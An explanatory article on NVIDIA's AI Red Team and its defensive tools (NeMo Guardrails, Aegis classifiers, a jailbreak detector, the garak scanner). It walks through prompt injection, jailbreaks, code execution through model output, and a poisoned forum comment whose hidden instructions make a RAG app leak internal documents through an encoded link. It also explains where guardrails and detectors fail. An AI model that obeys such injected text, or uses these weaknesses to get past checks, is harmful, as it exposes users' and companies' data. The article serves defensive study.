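# The NVIDIA AI Red Team and NVIDIA's AI safety tools: NeMo Guardrails, Aegis and garak

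## The NVIDIA AI Red Team and how NeMo Guardrails works

The NVIDIA AI Red Team is a group at the chipmaker NVIDIA that attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, and publishes some of its findings. "Red team" is a security term for people who attack a system with its owner's permission. NVIDIA also gives away software for defenders. NeMo Guardrails lets developers put checks around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Aegis is a family of datasets and classifiers for detecting harmful text, and garak is a scanner that sends known attacks to a model and scores the replies.

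### The team and its work

NVIDIA introduced the team publicly in June 2023. It wrote at the time that the team consisted of offensive security professionals (people who break into systems for a living) and data scientists, working within information security. The team needs both skills because of what it tests. NVIDIA's definition of a machine-learning system includes the web server that hosts a model, the store of training data and any program that acts on the model's output, so an attacker has many ways in besides the model. An assessment covers reconnaissance, ordinary software flaws, attacks specific to models such as poisoning the training data, and "harm and abuse", which includes bias and malicious use. NVIDIA chose to keep these skills together rather than split the work among separate teams. It reported that its data scientists were now receiving CVEs, entries in the public catalog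 of software flaws, and that its security staff were appearing on academic papers.

The team overlaps with product security, the staff who secure NVIDIA's products. In *Practical LLM Security*, a 2024 talk at the Black Hat security conference, NVIDIA principal security architect Rich Harang listed twelve people from the two groups under the words "One team". He said they had helped test and secure dozens of LLM systems.

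In October 2025 NVIDIA described the AI Red Team's job as evaluating AI systems for weaknesses before the systems reach production. A finding can delay a launch. For one serious flaw, Harang's slides listed blocking the release as the short-term remedy. According to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from February 2025, another group, an "LLM red team", also checks the company's models and infrastructure, and NVIDIA postpones models that fall short. NVIDIA did not say how many releases it had postponed.

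The team has recently written mostly about agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through other software. As of July 30, four of the five 2026 posts in NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* listing were about agents.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and code execution

Many of the team's findings stem from the way LLMs receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as a single run of text. Nothing in the model's design marks some of that text as commands and the rest as data. Harang illustrated this with a request to translate into German a sentence that told the model to do some arithmetic instead. Of the three replies on the slide, one gave a translation, one did the arithmetic and one did both.

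A prompt injection is text that exploits this property to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in other material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant that summarizes an inbox might read a stranger's email containing instructions to misreport the other emails.

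A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its rules about what it may say. For example, a model that normally refuses to write abusive text might write it if a user presents the request as part of a story.

The inbox assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. For example, when an employee asks how much parental leave the company gives, the application finds the relevant paragraphs in the staff handbook and the model answers from them. NVIDIA reported two common weaknesses in such systems. The document store may not enforce read permissions, so a question can bring up a file the employee shouldn't see. Too many people may also be able to add documents to the store, which lets an attacker insert an indirect injection.

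Remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on someone else's computer, becomes a risk when an application runs code written by a model. For example, a data-analysis assistant might turn a request for a sales chart into a Python program and run it on the company's server. If a prompt injection changes what the model writes, the server runs the attacker's program, possibly with access to everything else the application can reach. NVIDIA listed this among the team's three most significant findings, along with insecure RAG permissions and chat windows that leak data through links and images.

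### Content safety and security

Content safety concerns harm in the text itself, such as abuse, a biased judgment or instructions for a crime, while security concerns harm to data, systems or permissions. A bank's chatbot that insults a customer has a content-safety problem. If it politely tells one customer another customer's balance, it has a security problem that a filter for offensive language would not catch.

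At the start of the Black Hat talk, Harang described ethics, fairness and trustworthiness as important but not "security". He put jailbreaking outside security too, with a slide that read "Still not a security issue", "Unless you really squint hard". NVIDIA later used the same distinction in its definition of LLM red teaming. Security red teaming covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and needs people with a security background to judge the findings. Content-based red teaming tests for outputs that break the rules for a model's behavior, and typically needs an ethics or legal team.

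Prompt injection can be a security problem or a content problem. NVIDIA lists it under security only where someone uses it to violate a security property, but the same technique can also produce an offensive poem. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the toolkit, treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as one problem, "prompt injection (or jailbreak) attacks". In its launch post for the toolkit, NVIDIA promised topical, safety and security guardrails, with the security guardrails meant to stop a model from running malicious code or making risky calls to outside software. Because "guardrail" covers all three types, whether a particular rail protects data or only cleans up language depends on what it checks.

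### The five rails

A model's maker can train rules into the model, but an application developer cannot easily change them afterwards. To supplement these rules, Rebedea and colleagues proposed "programmable" rails, which developers write themselves. The rails apply while the application runs and work with different models. The NeMo Guardrails toolkit acts as a proxy that messages pass through on their way to and from the model. Developers write conversational rules in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python conventions. NVIDIA distributes the toolkit as open-source software.

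In 2023 the designers distinguished topical rails, which steer a conversation, from execution rails, which call a developer's own code. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* now divides the rails into five types by when they act.

| Rail | What it acts on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message, before the main model receives it | Allow it, alter it (for instance, mask a card number) or reject it |
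| Retrieval | Passages that a RAG system has fetched | Drop or alter a passage before it enters the prompt |
| Dialog | The course of the conversation | Choose the next step: a reply or an action |
| Execution | Calls to tools and other software | Check what goes into a call and what comes back |
| Output | The model's answer, before the user sees it | Allow, edit or block it |

Dialog rails are the most distinctive part of the design. They work on canonical forms, which are short paraphrases of a message's meaning. In an example NVIDIA gave at the launch, the developer writes the form "express greeting" and lists a few sample messages under it, such as "Hi" and "Hello!". A flow then defines what should happen next. In this case, the bot returns the greeting and asks how the user is.

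NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages between a new message and a reply. First, the toolkit searches the developer's samples for the five closest in meaning to the message by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar numbers. It puts these samples into a prompt along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far, and an LLM writes the message's canonical form. Then the toolkit looks for a flow that fits. If one of the developer's flows applies, the toolkit uses it; otherwise, it finds the five most relevant flows and has the LLM predict a next step using them as examples. Finally, the bot sends a reply, which according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* is a fixed message if the developer supplied one and is otherwise written by the LLM.

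Older chatbot software sorts each message into a fixed list of intents. NeMo Guardrails uses the samples only as a guide, so the LLM may write a canonical form that no developer anticipated. This makes the bot more flexible. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel bot with a flow for booking bus tickets should improvise a similar one for flights. But a written rule takes effect only if the LLM gives the message a canonical form that matches it. The designers tested this on 231 banking messages covering 77 intents. They found that each canonical form needed at least three samples for good results, and that the forms OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo produced varied so much that it helped to accept similar forms instead of requiring an exact match.

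### A customer's question, step by step

Banking remains a typical use. In *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, a tutorial for customers of the software company Red Hat, Etikala (2026) places the toolkit as a proxy in front of an example customer-service agent for a bank, without changing the agent's code.

Suppose such a bank has configured all five rails, and a customer pastes in a card number and asks why a card payment in Lisbon cost extra. One input rail masks the number and another finds no sign of a jailbreak. The LLM turns the message into "ask about card fee", which matches a flow that begins by looking up the customer's recent payments. An execution rail checks the request to the payments system and the record that comes back. NVIDIA's *Overview* advises developers to isolate all authentication information from the LLM, so the customer's login details should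 never reach it.

The next step in the flow is an explanation. The application fetches passages about foreign payments from the bank's documents, and a retrieval rail drops one that comes from an internal staff memo. (This order follows the worked example in the *Colang Architecture Guide*, where the lookup comes after the choice of next step. The *Architecture Overview* places retrieval before the dialog stage.) The LLM writes an answer, and an output rail compares it with the remaining passages. NVIDIA's sample script for such a check removes the answer if its accuracy score is below 0.5, and the bot tells the user that it does not know. If the customer had asked whom to vote for, a flow for political questions could have sent a fixed refusal.

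### Which checks are code and which are models

Only part of NeMo Guardrails is ordinary code. Once a canonical form exists, following a written flow and sending a fixed message require no model. Developers can also write checks as plain Python functions. According to the release note in *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.14.0*, version 0.14.0 added an output rail against code injection that uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool from malware detection. A fixed pattern always produces the same result on the same text, but it matches only what its author thought to describe.

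Other rails call a specialized model, such as one that detects names and phone numbers, or a content-safety classifier from the Aegis line. The self-check rails use a general LLM as a judge. In the version Rebedea and colleagues described, the input rail prompts an LLM to answer yes or no to whether the user's message would lead a model to break its rules. The output rail has an LLM judge whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. A fact-checking rail has it judge whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer, and a hallucination rail has the model answer the same question several times, then has an LLM judge whether the answers agree. Because the input rail's judge reads the user's message, an attacker can use that message to try to manipulate the judge as well.

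In the designers' tests, gpt-3.5-turbo with both the input and output rails on blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and turned away 2% of helpful ones. With no rails, it blocked 93% of harmful requests, so the model's own training accounted for most of the blocking, and the rails stopped most of the harmful requests it missed. These results concern content safety, and the harmful requests were those with the highest harm scores in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which probably makes them easier to recognize than a disguised attack. The fact-checking rail was right 80% of the time. The hallucination rail raised the share of unanswerable questions that gpt-3.5-turbo handled properly from 65% to 95%, on a test of only 20 questions.

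The three dialog stages run one after another, and Rebedea and colleagues put their cost and delay at about three times those of a plain reply. NVIDIA has since added a setting that skips the first LLM call by using the canonical form of the closest sample, and another that asks the LLM for all three stages at once. NVIDIA now advertises that up to five rails running in parallel add only about half a second, while raising compliance with a set of policies by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5 (it gives both figures). The compliance figures are NVIDIA's own and don't measure how well the rails resist a determined attacker.

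Since 2023, the toolkit's focus appears to have shifted from scripting conversations to filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The dialog stage runs only if a developer has defined at least one canonical form, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output rails as the most common. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* state that version 0.22.0 extended a faster engine for these rails, and GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* dates that release to May 22, 2026. Many applications probably use only the input and output rails, without scripting any dialog.

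### Who maintains the toolkit, and who tests it

NVIDIA maintains NeMo Guardrails as part of NeMo, its suite of software for building AI applications. Jonathan Cohen, who announced the toolkit in *Right on Track*, wrote the 2023 paper with four others, and none of the five is on Harang's list of red-team and product-security staff. The clearest public link between the two groups is Leon Derczynski, who is on the list. According to his NVIDIA profile, he researches LLM security and heads garak "with the NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails team".

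NVIDIA published the results of a vulnerability scan of one sample bot with the first beta of NeMo Guardrails, version 0.6.0, according to the release note in *github NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0*. The AI Red Team has also attacked applications that had guardrails, although Harang's slides do not name the guardrail product. No public source shows that the red team routinely tests NeMo Guardrails itself.

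## The Aegis content-safety models and the jailbreak detector

In January 2025 NVIDIA announced three small models that developers can use as rails in NeMo Guardrails, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. One detects harmful content, one keeps conversations on approved topics, and one detects jailbreaks. The content model comes from Aegis, a project that began with a dataset in 2024. The jailbreak detector is separate from Aegis and much simpler.

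### How people labeled the Aegis conversations

A content-safety classifier learns from examples that people have marked as safe or harmful. Meta had not fully released the data behind its classifier, Llama Guard. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for public use. They took prompts from a collection by Anthropic and had a Mistral model write the replies, which gave them 26,541 examples. At least three of their twelve annotators labeled each example, and the annotators agreed about 74% of the time.

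The twelve main categories are hate, harassment, threats, violence, profanity, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning and private personal information. Another category, "Other", covers nine less common hazards, including fraud, malware and unauthorized advice. Annotators could also mark an ambiguous example "Needs Caution", which lets each developer decide whether to block such text. The annotators marked 10,085 examples as safe but only 91 as threats and 66 as sexual content involving minors.

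The annotators judged each conversation as a whole. If a user asked how to build a bomb and the model refused, the conversation counted as unsafe even though the reply was fine. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a "jury" of three LLMs. Where people had marked a conversation unsafe, the jury decided by majority vote whether the reply was harmful.

The second dataset has 34,248 samples, about half of them prompts without a reply, and draws on several more collections, including one of jailbreaks. Mistral's model had complied with many harmful requests, so the researchers used Google's Gemma to write 5,200 refusals. NVIDIA advertises the dataset as "over 35,000 human-annotated data samples", but the jury supplied some of the labels on replies. The number of human annotations is also unclear, because Ghosh and colleagues give the same total, 86,736, for both versions,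 which is too few for three annotations per sample in the larger one.

### What the classifiers score

In both projects, the researchers trained a small set of added weights on top of an existing LLM. The resulting classifier takes the list of categories and either a prompt or a prompt with its reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and any categories that apply.

The researchers mainly report F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1.

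In 2024 Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard, one that treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe and one that treats it as safe. On NVIDIA's test set, the stricter version had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the original Llama Guard. On a dataset from OpenAI, it scored 0.68, below the original's 0.76, while the more permissive version scored 0.77. A measure of how well a model ranks harmful text above harmless text, regardless of the cut-off, rose only from 0.930 to 0.941 on NVIDIA's test set. Llama Guard could already distinguish most harmful examples from harmless ones, so the training probably helped mainly by moving the line between safe and unsafe to where NVIDIA's annotators had drawn it.

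The 2024 paper also proposed using several classifiers, with an algorithm that learns which one to trust. For each message, the algorithm picks a classifier and then receives feedback, for example from a company's compliance staff, on how serious the classifier's mistake was, if it made one. The researchers measure "regret", the algorithm's expected total loss minus that of the single classifier that did best over the whole period. For T messages and K classifiers, regret grows no faster than √(T log K), so the average regret per message shrinks toward zero as T grows. The guarantee is only relative to the best classifier in the set, so it gives no protection against an attack that all of them miss.

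For the 2025 classifier, Ghosh and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their best version averaged 0.816 across four scores on outside test sets, against 0.764 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.828 for WildGuard, a research classifier. Three of those four scores come from tests that resemble WildGuard's training data. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, where NVIDIA's model had the same kind of advantage, a version of it scored 0.868 on prompts and 0.866 on replies, against 0.819 and 0.835 for WildGuard. The two models appear about equally good, though part of the similarity may come from the jury, whose members the researchers chose by how closely their verdicts matched WildGuard's. In a simpler version of NVIDIA's model, leaving out the jury's labels reduced F1 on one set of replies from 0.753 to 0.511.

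### From Aegis to Nemotron

NVIDIA has renamed the Aegis line more than once. The classifier it launched in January 2025 was called Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety. NVIDIA's later safety recipe for developers uses a classifier called Llama Nemotron Safety Guard v2 and the Aegis 2.0 dataset, renamed "Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2". *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, from March 2026, can judge an image along with the text.

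The newest model in the line appears to be NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, from June 2026. It has 4 billion parameters, half as many as the 2025 classifier, and supports twelve languages. It still uses the Aegis 2.0 categories. On the Aegis 2.0 test, its F1 is 0.86 for prompts and 0.85 for replies, almost the same as the larger model's. It wrongly flagged 3%, 6% and 0.1% of the items in three sets of images and questions that NVIDIA assumed were all harmless.

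Developers can also replace Nemotron 3.5's standard categories with their own policy. On a benchmark of such policies, it scored 0.90 for prompt injection, or 0.88 when it wrote out its reasoning first. A content-safety model can therefore check for some attacks, but only if the developer's policy covers them.

### The jailbreak detector

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) describes the method behind NVIDIA's detector. The detector first converts the user's message into an embedding of 768 numbers. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees, then classifies the message. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the numbers, and the trees' combined result determines whether the message counts as a jailbreak. The best version had 100 trees. In NVIDIA's current setup guide, the detector runs as an input rail.

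NVIDIA wrote that it trained the detector on "17,000 known challenging and successful jailbreaks", and VentureBeat repeated the number. However, Galinkin and Sablotny reported a dataset of 17,085 examples, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks and 15,505 were not. A detector needs harmless examples too, but NVIDIA's description overstates the number of jailbreaks more than tenfold. NVIDIA's model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, lists a partly different set of sources, with about 8,200 examples in all, but gives the same error rates as the paper, so it is unclear exactly what data went into the released model.

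The researchers tested the detector on three sets of prompts.

| Test set | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 22% | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| ToxicChat, real conversations with a chatbot | 81% | 0.2% | 0.28 |
| JailbreakHub, prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places | 4% | 0.4% | 0.96 |

NVIDIA's model card gives only the JailbreakHub result. Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic set, but it comes from the same research project as most of their training data, which probably makes it easier for their detector. The ToxicChat result may be a better guide to unfamiliar jailbreaks, although the researchers found some errors in ToxicChat's labels.

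Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are jailbreaks. At its JailbreakHub rates, the detector would catch about 96 of them and wrongly block about 420 harmless messages. At its ToxicChat rates, it would catch about 19 and wrongly block about 240. The detector's main strength is its low false-alarm rate. Meta's PromptGuard missed only 19% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, but it flagged 51% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub, which would make most chatbots unusable.

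The published evidence does not show that the red team built either Aegis or the detector. Erick Galinkin co-wrote the detector paper and the first Aegis paper, and he co-wrote the garak paper with Leon Derczynski, who is on Harang's staff list. But the detector paper lists its two authors' affiliation only as NVIDIA, and neither Aegis author list identifies anyone as a red team member. Aegis has a clearer link to NeMo Guardrails, since three of the toolkit paper's five authors, Traian Rebedea, Makesh Sreedhar and Christopher Parisien, also worked on Aegis 2.0.

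### Testing the rails together

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* tests the three January 2025 models on a sample chatbot that answers questions from company documents. NVIDIA wrote policies for the bot and put together 215 interactions, each with a description of the correct behavior, such as a refusal. An LLM judge compared the bot's answers with these descriptions. NVIDIA recommends running the judge several times and having people check a sample of its verdicts and any that are inconsistent.

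| Rails in use | Policy compliance | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds |
| Content safety | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

(NVIDIA labels the compliance column "policy violations detected", but its description of the test fits compliance better.)

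With all three models, compliance rose by 24 percentage points, or about a third, and the delay grew by about half a second. The gain in compliance is smaller than the one NVIDIA advertises for the toolkit. Topic control, which keeps the bot on its subject, produced the largest single gain, nearly 10 points. NVIDIA did not separately report how many legitimate questions the bot refused, and it did not describe any test in which an attacker had tampered with the company documents.

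### A poisoned forum post

The red team worked through an attack of that kind in September 2025, when it published the AI Kill Chain, a framework for describing attacks on AI applications. *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes five stages. The attacker studies the system (recon), then places malicious text where the model will read it (poison). The model follows that text (hijack), the text stays in the system (persist), and the harm occurs (impact). Attacks on agents can also go back through earlier stages and spread.

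The team's example is a RAG application whose document store holds both restricted internal documents and comments from a public developer forum. During recon, the attacker reads the documentation and experiments with the application. The jailbreak detector might flag some of these experiments because they arrive as user messages. The attacker may also learn which guardrails the application has and how they work.

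The attacker then posts a forum comment containing instructions in invisible characters, and the application copies it into its store. The comment never passes through the input rails, so the jailbreak detector can flag it only if the developers also run the detector on incoming documents, which NVIDIA suggests. A filter for invisible characters could also catch it.

Later, another user asks an innocent question on a related topic. The application retrieves the comment along with internal documents, and the LLM follows the comment's hidden instructions and encodes the documents in its answer. The input rails examine only the innocent question. A retrieval rail could drop the comment if it runs a check that recognizes the attack. Otherwise the comment stays in the store and can affect more users until someone finds it, perhaps from a log of each answer's sources.

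When the user's browser displays the answer, it sends the encoded documents to the attacker's server. An output rail that removes web addresses would prevent many leaks of this type. The toolkit's code-injection rail would help only if one of its patterns matches this kind of output.

An Aegis classifier could correctly find nothing harmful in the comment, the question or the answer, because the attack needs no threats, slurs or requests for weapons. The Aegis categories do include private information and malware, so a classifier might flag a visible list of customers' addresses. But the stolen documents may be business plans with no personal data, and the encoding hides their contents. A developer could run Nemotron 3.5 on retrieved passages with a policy against prompt injection, though its benchmark score may not predict how well it detects invisible text in a forum comment.

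NVIDIA wrote that guardrails, or tools such as its jailbreak detector, "can help complicate prompt injection" through public sources. The cautious wording is justified, because Galinkin and Sablotny trained and tested the detector on prompts for chatbots and did not report how often it misses instructions inside documents. The detector also reduces each text to a single set of numbers, so a short instruction in a long, ordinary comment may change those numbers too little to be detected. An attacker whose comment fails can rewrite it and post again. Galinkin and Sablotny cite earlier research in which attackers who adapted to machine-learning defenses broke every defense evaluated, but they note that nobody had studied this thoroughly for language models.

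NVIDIA was more definite about keeping trusted and untrusted text apart. If the application had used separate LLM calls for the forum comments and the internal documents, the hijacked call would have had no internal documents to leak, even if the detector had missed the comment.

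## Scanning with garak and the NVIDIA safety recipe

garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) automates part of the search for weaknesses like these, helping developers find them before an attacker does. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Nmap, a program that sends messages to the computers on a network and uses their answers to work out what is running on them. garak similarly sends prompts to a model and uses its replies to look for weaknesses.

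### How a scan works

The target can be anything that takes and returns text, from a bare model to a finished chatbot with its guardrails switched on. garak runs a series of probes against it, each designed to cause one kind of failure, such as writing malware, repeating training data or obeying an injected instruction. A run can send thousands of prompts. Since an LLM may refuse a request once and comply the next time, garak can collect several replies, or "generations", to each prompt. Optional "buffs" vary the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them.

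Detectors then decide whether each attack succeeded. Some search the reply for telltale phrases, and others are classifiers trained to recognize problems such as toxic language. One detector checks whether the software packages a model recommends exist in a public index, because an attacker could register a name the model made up and publish malware under it. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword detector finds only one known problem. A jailbroken model could pass if its reply lacked the expected phrase.

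After a scan, garak produces a full log, a summary and a "hitlog" of the prompts and replies where an attack succeeded. The hitlog is probably more useful to a developer than the scores, because it shows what went wrong.

Most probes work through a fixed list of prompts. That makes a scan easy to repeat, but defenders can learn to do well on known attacks without becoming safer against new ones. garak therefore includes some adaptive probes. In one, a second LLM trained on earlier conversations in which models had failed talks with the target and adjusts its messages to the replies.

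### Who develops garak

Three of the paper's five authors, Leon Derczynski, Erick Galinkin and Jeffrey Martin, listed NVIDIA as their employer. The other two worked at the company vijil and at the IT University of Copenhagen, where Derczynski is also a professor. According to garak's installation notes, its code moved to NVIDIA's GitHub organization from elsewhere. The code is open source, and outside contributors help NVIDIA update it.

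NVIDIA credits garak to NVIDIA Research, not to the AI Red Team, although Derczynski is on Harang's staff list. In its account of the 2024 security conferences, NVIDIA called Derczynski and Galinkin "researchers". They demonstrated garak at DEF CON, a hacker convention, when the tool had nearly 120 probes.

### Calculating a protection rate

NVIDIA's *garak run*, the report of a scan from December 2023, contains enough detail to reproduce a score. The target was the ABC bot, a sample application for NeMo Guardrails, with dialog rails on. garak collected five replies to each prompt. Four probes tried to make the bot write malware, and the bot passed on 90.0%, 93.3%, 94.3% and 97.3% of its replies. The protection rate for the category is their mean:

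(90.0 + 93.3 + 94.3 + 97.3) / 4 = 93.7%

Each probe counts equally, however many prompts it contains, so the result is an average of averages and can differ from the share of all attempts that failed. The detector's name, "AnyCode", suggests that it treats any code in a reply as a failure, even if the code would not work as malware.

Some probes use two detectors. For one jailbreak in the "dan" category, named after prompts that tell a model it can "do anything now", one detector passed 60% of the replies and the other passed none, so garak gave the probe the average, 30%. The mean across all 15 probes in the category was 61.3%.

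In garak's user guide, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes don't share a common scale. The ABC bot's scores of 93.7% for malware and 61.3% for jailbreaks therefore do not establish that it resists malware requests better than it resists jailbreaks. It makes more sense to compare scores from the same probe before and after a change, as NVIDIA did with this bot.

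### The ABC bot under four levels of protection

NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports four scans of the bot, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The first had no protection. The second added general instructions to the prompt, the third added dialog rails that refuse unwanted topics, and the fourth added moderation rails, in which an LLM checks inputs and outputs. These are the protection rates for six of the 12 categories:

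| Category | What the probes attempt | No protection | Instructions | Plus dialog rails | Plus moderation rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malwaregen | Get malware written | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| knownbadsignatures | Get test strings that security software flags | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| leakreplay | Get training text repeated | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| continuation | Get a slur completed | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
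| goodside | Assorted known tricks | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| dan | Jailbreak the model | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

With every layer on, nine of the 12 categories reached 100% protection. Much of the improvement came from the simplest layer, the instructions. Against malware requests, the instructions alone raised protection by 42 points, and all the rails together added less than 8 more. But the instructions also made the bot more likely to complete slurs.

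The "dan" score fell when NVIDIA added the moderation rails, although an extra check shouldn't make a jailbreak easier. NVIDIA does not explain the drop. If the last scan used the same settings as the one from December 2023, the difference is about 13 detector verdicts out of roughly 150, so it could be chance. The bot still failed about half of this test with all its rails on.

The published table also leaves out the "glitch" category, which tests whether unusual word fragments make a model misbehave. The bot scored only 4.8% on it in the scan with dialog rails.

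### The update proposed in 2026

In March 2026 Martin proposed replacing these results with new garak 0.14.0 scans of the ABC bot, now running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. NVIDIA published a preview with 16 categories, 14 of which reached 100% with all the rails on. Six of the 16 are shown below.

| Category | What the probes attempt | No protection | Instructions | Plus dialog rails | Plus moderation rails |
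|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malwaregen | Get malware written | 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| promptinject | Inject instructions directly | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| latentinjection | Hide instructions in a document | 99% | 29% | 99% | 100% |
| dan | Jailbreak the model | 16% | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| topic | Draw the bot into controversial subjects | 45% | 13% | 45% | 47% |
| tap | Use jailbreaks that another LLM has refined | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |

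The "tap" result is the most worrying because it suggests that jailbreaks refined by trial and error can get past both the dialog rails and the LLM that checks inputs and outputs. A low "topic" score may matter less, since whether a model should discuss controversial subjects is a question of content policy, and discussing them need not expose any data.

With general instructions, the bot did worse in 12 of the 16 categories than it did with no protection, although the text accompanying the table states that such instructions can reduce the success of attacks. The scores with no protection are also close to those with dialog rails in most categories. This may mean that the four versions of the bot differed in some way besides the listed protections.

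The two tables are not a reliable record of progress, because the bot runs on a different model and the probes have changed, even in categories that kept their names. The older table also uses the mean score, while the newer one uses the lower quartile, the value that about a quarter of the results fall below. For the 15 "dan" probes in the December 2023 scan, the lower quartile would be about 45%, compared with the mean of 61.3%. A lower quartile of 100% does not show that every attack failed, since up to a quarter of the results could be worse.

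Neither table counts legitimate requests that the rails wrongly blocked. A bot that refused every message would be useless but still get excellent scores in most categories. NVIDIA acknowledges the gap and promises an analysis in a later release. The 100% score for hidden instructions also has limited scope, because garak sends the document as part of the user's message, where the input rails can inspect it. In the red team's forum example, the comment reached the model through the document store instead.

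As of June 10, 2026, NVIDIA had not adopted the update, and its documentation still showed the gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct results. NVIDIA's release notes for versions 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 of the toolkit do not mention new scans, so it is unclear whether the newer table has since replaced the older one.

### The safety recipe

A scan finds problems but does not fix them. In July 2025 NVIDIA published a "safety recipe" for companies that want to build agents on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The recipe combined garak, the Aegis data and NeMo Guardrails in four steps.

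1. **Evaluate.** The developer scans the model with garak and tests it for harmful content, then compares the results with the company's own thresholds.
2. **Post-train.** The developer trains the model further on a blend of four datasets. The model being trained, or a close relative, writes the responses, which is meant to improve safety without changing its other behavior much.
3. **Deploy.** After repeating the tests, including tests of ordinary accuracy, the developer packages the model with NVIDIA's software for running models.
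4. **Add guardrails.** The developer runs the model behind NeMo Guardrails, with the three models from January 2025 as rails.

NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* lists eight of the company's H100 or A100 data-center processors as the minimum for hosting the recipe's main model.

NVIDIA reported that the recipe raised an open-weight model's content-safety score from 88% to 94% and its security score from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. NVIDIA compared the model before and after post-training, so the figures exclude any effect of the guardrails in the fourth step. In part of the content-safety test, an Aegis classifier judged replies to prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. Some of the content-safety gain may therefore reflect closer agreement with NVIDIA's definition of harm, although the test also included an outside dataset and judge.

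NVIDIA defined the security score as the percentage of garak probes on which the model performs above average, so a score of 63% does not mean that the model resisted 63% of attacks. According to garak's *Calibration*, the averages come from a "bag" of recent models. If those models resist a certain jailbreak 20% of the time on average, a model that resists it 30% of the time counts as above average, even though the jailbreak usually works. If the average on another probe is 98%, a model that resists 97% of the time counts as below average.

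The 7-point rise therefore means that the model went from beating the average on 56% of probes to beating it on 63%. The score does not show whether this came from large improvements or from small ones on a few probes where the model had been just below average. The score also depends on which models it is compared with, so the same model could score lower later because those models had improved.

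NVIDIA has since deprecated the blueprint, the downloadable version of the recipe. According to the blueprint's documentation, NVIDIA was no longer actively maintaining it as of April 22, 2026. NVIDIA recommends three products instead: NeMo Auditor for scanning before deployment, NeMo Guardrails for protection in use, and Safe Synthesizer for generating safe training data. As NVIDIA describes them, none of these products does the post-training that produced the reported gains.

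NeMo Auditor runs garak inside NVIDIA's larger platform for building AI applications. The user specifies a target, chooses probes and detectors, runs the audit and gets the same kinds of reports that garak produces on its own. NVIDIA's earlier guide *About Auditing Models* suggests auditing a model before and after fine-tuning, much as the recipe did. NVIDIA still labels NeMo Auditor "early access", with limited support and an interface that may change.

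### Testing a whole application

NVIDIA treats a model scan as only part of an audit. In August 2026, its *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* advised companies to examine the model together with the surrounding software, data flow, guardrails and deployment environment. garak can cover some of this by attacking a finished chatbot, as it did with the ABC bot. But if it receives only the final reply, it cannot show where in the application an attack succeeded or failed.

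In November 2025, NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI published *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. In it, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested the inner workings of NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches a user's documents and the web and then writes a report. They argue that fixed sets of attacks, citing garak as an example, are a useful baseline but too general for complex agents. An attack on a medical research assistant, for example, is more likely to work if it fits the assistant's task and the documents it reads.

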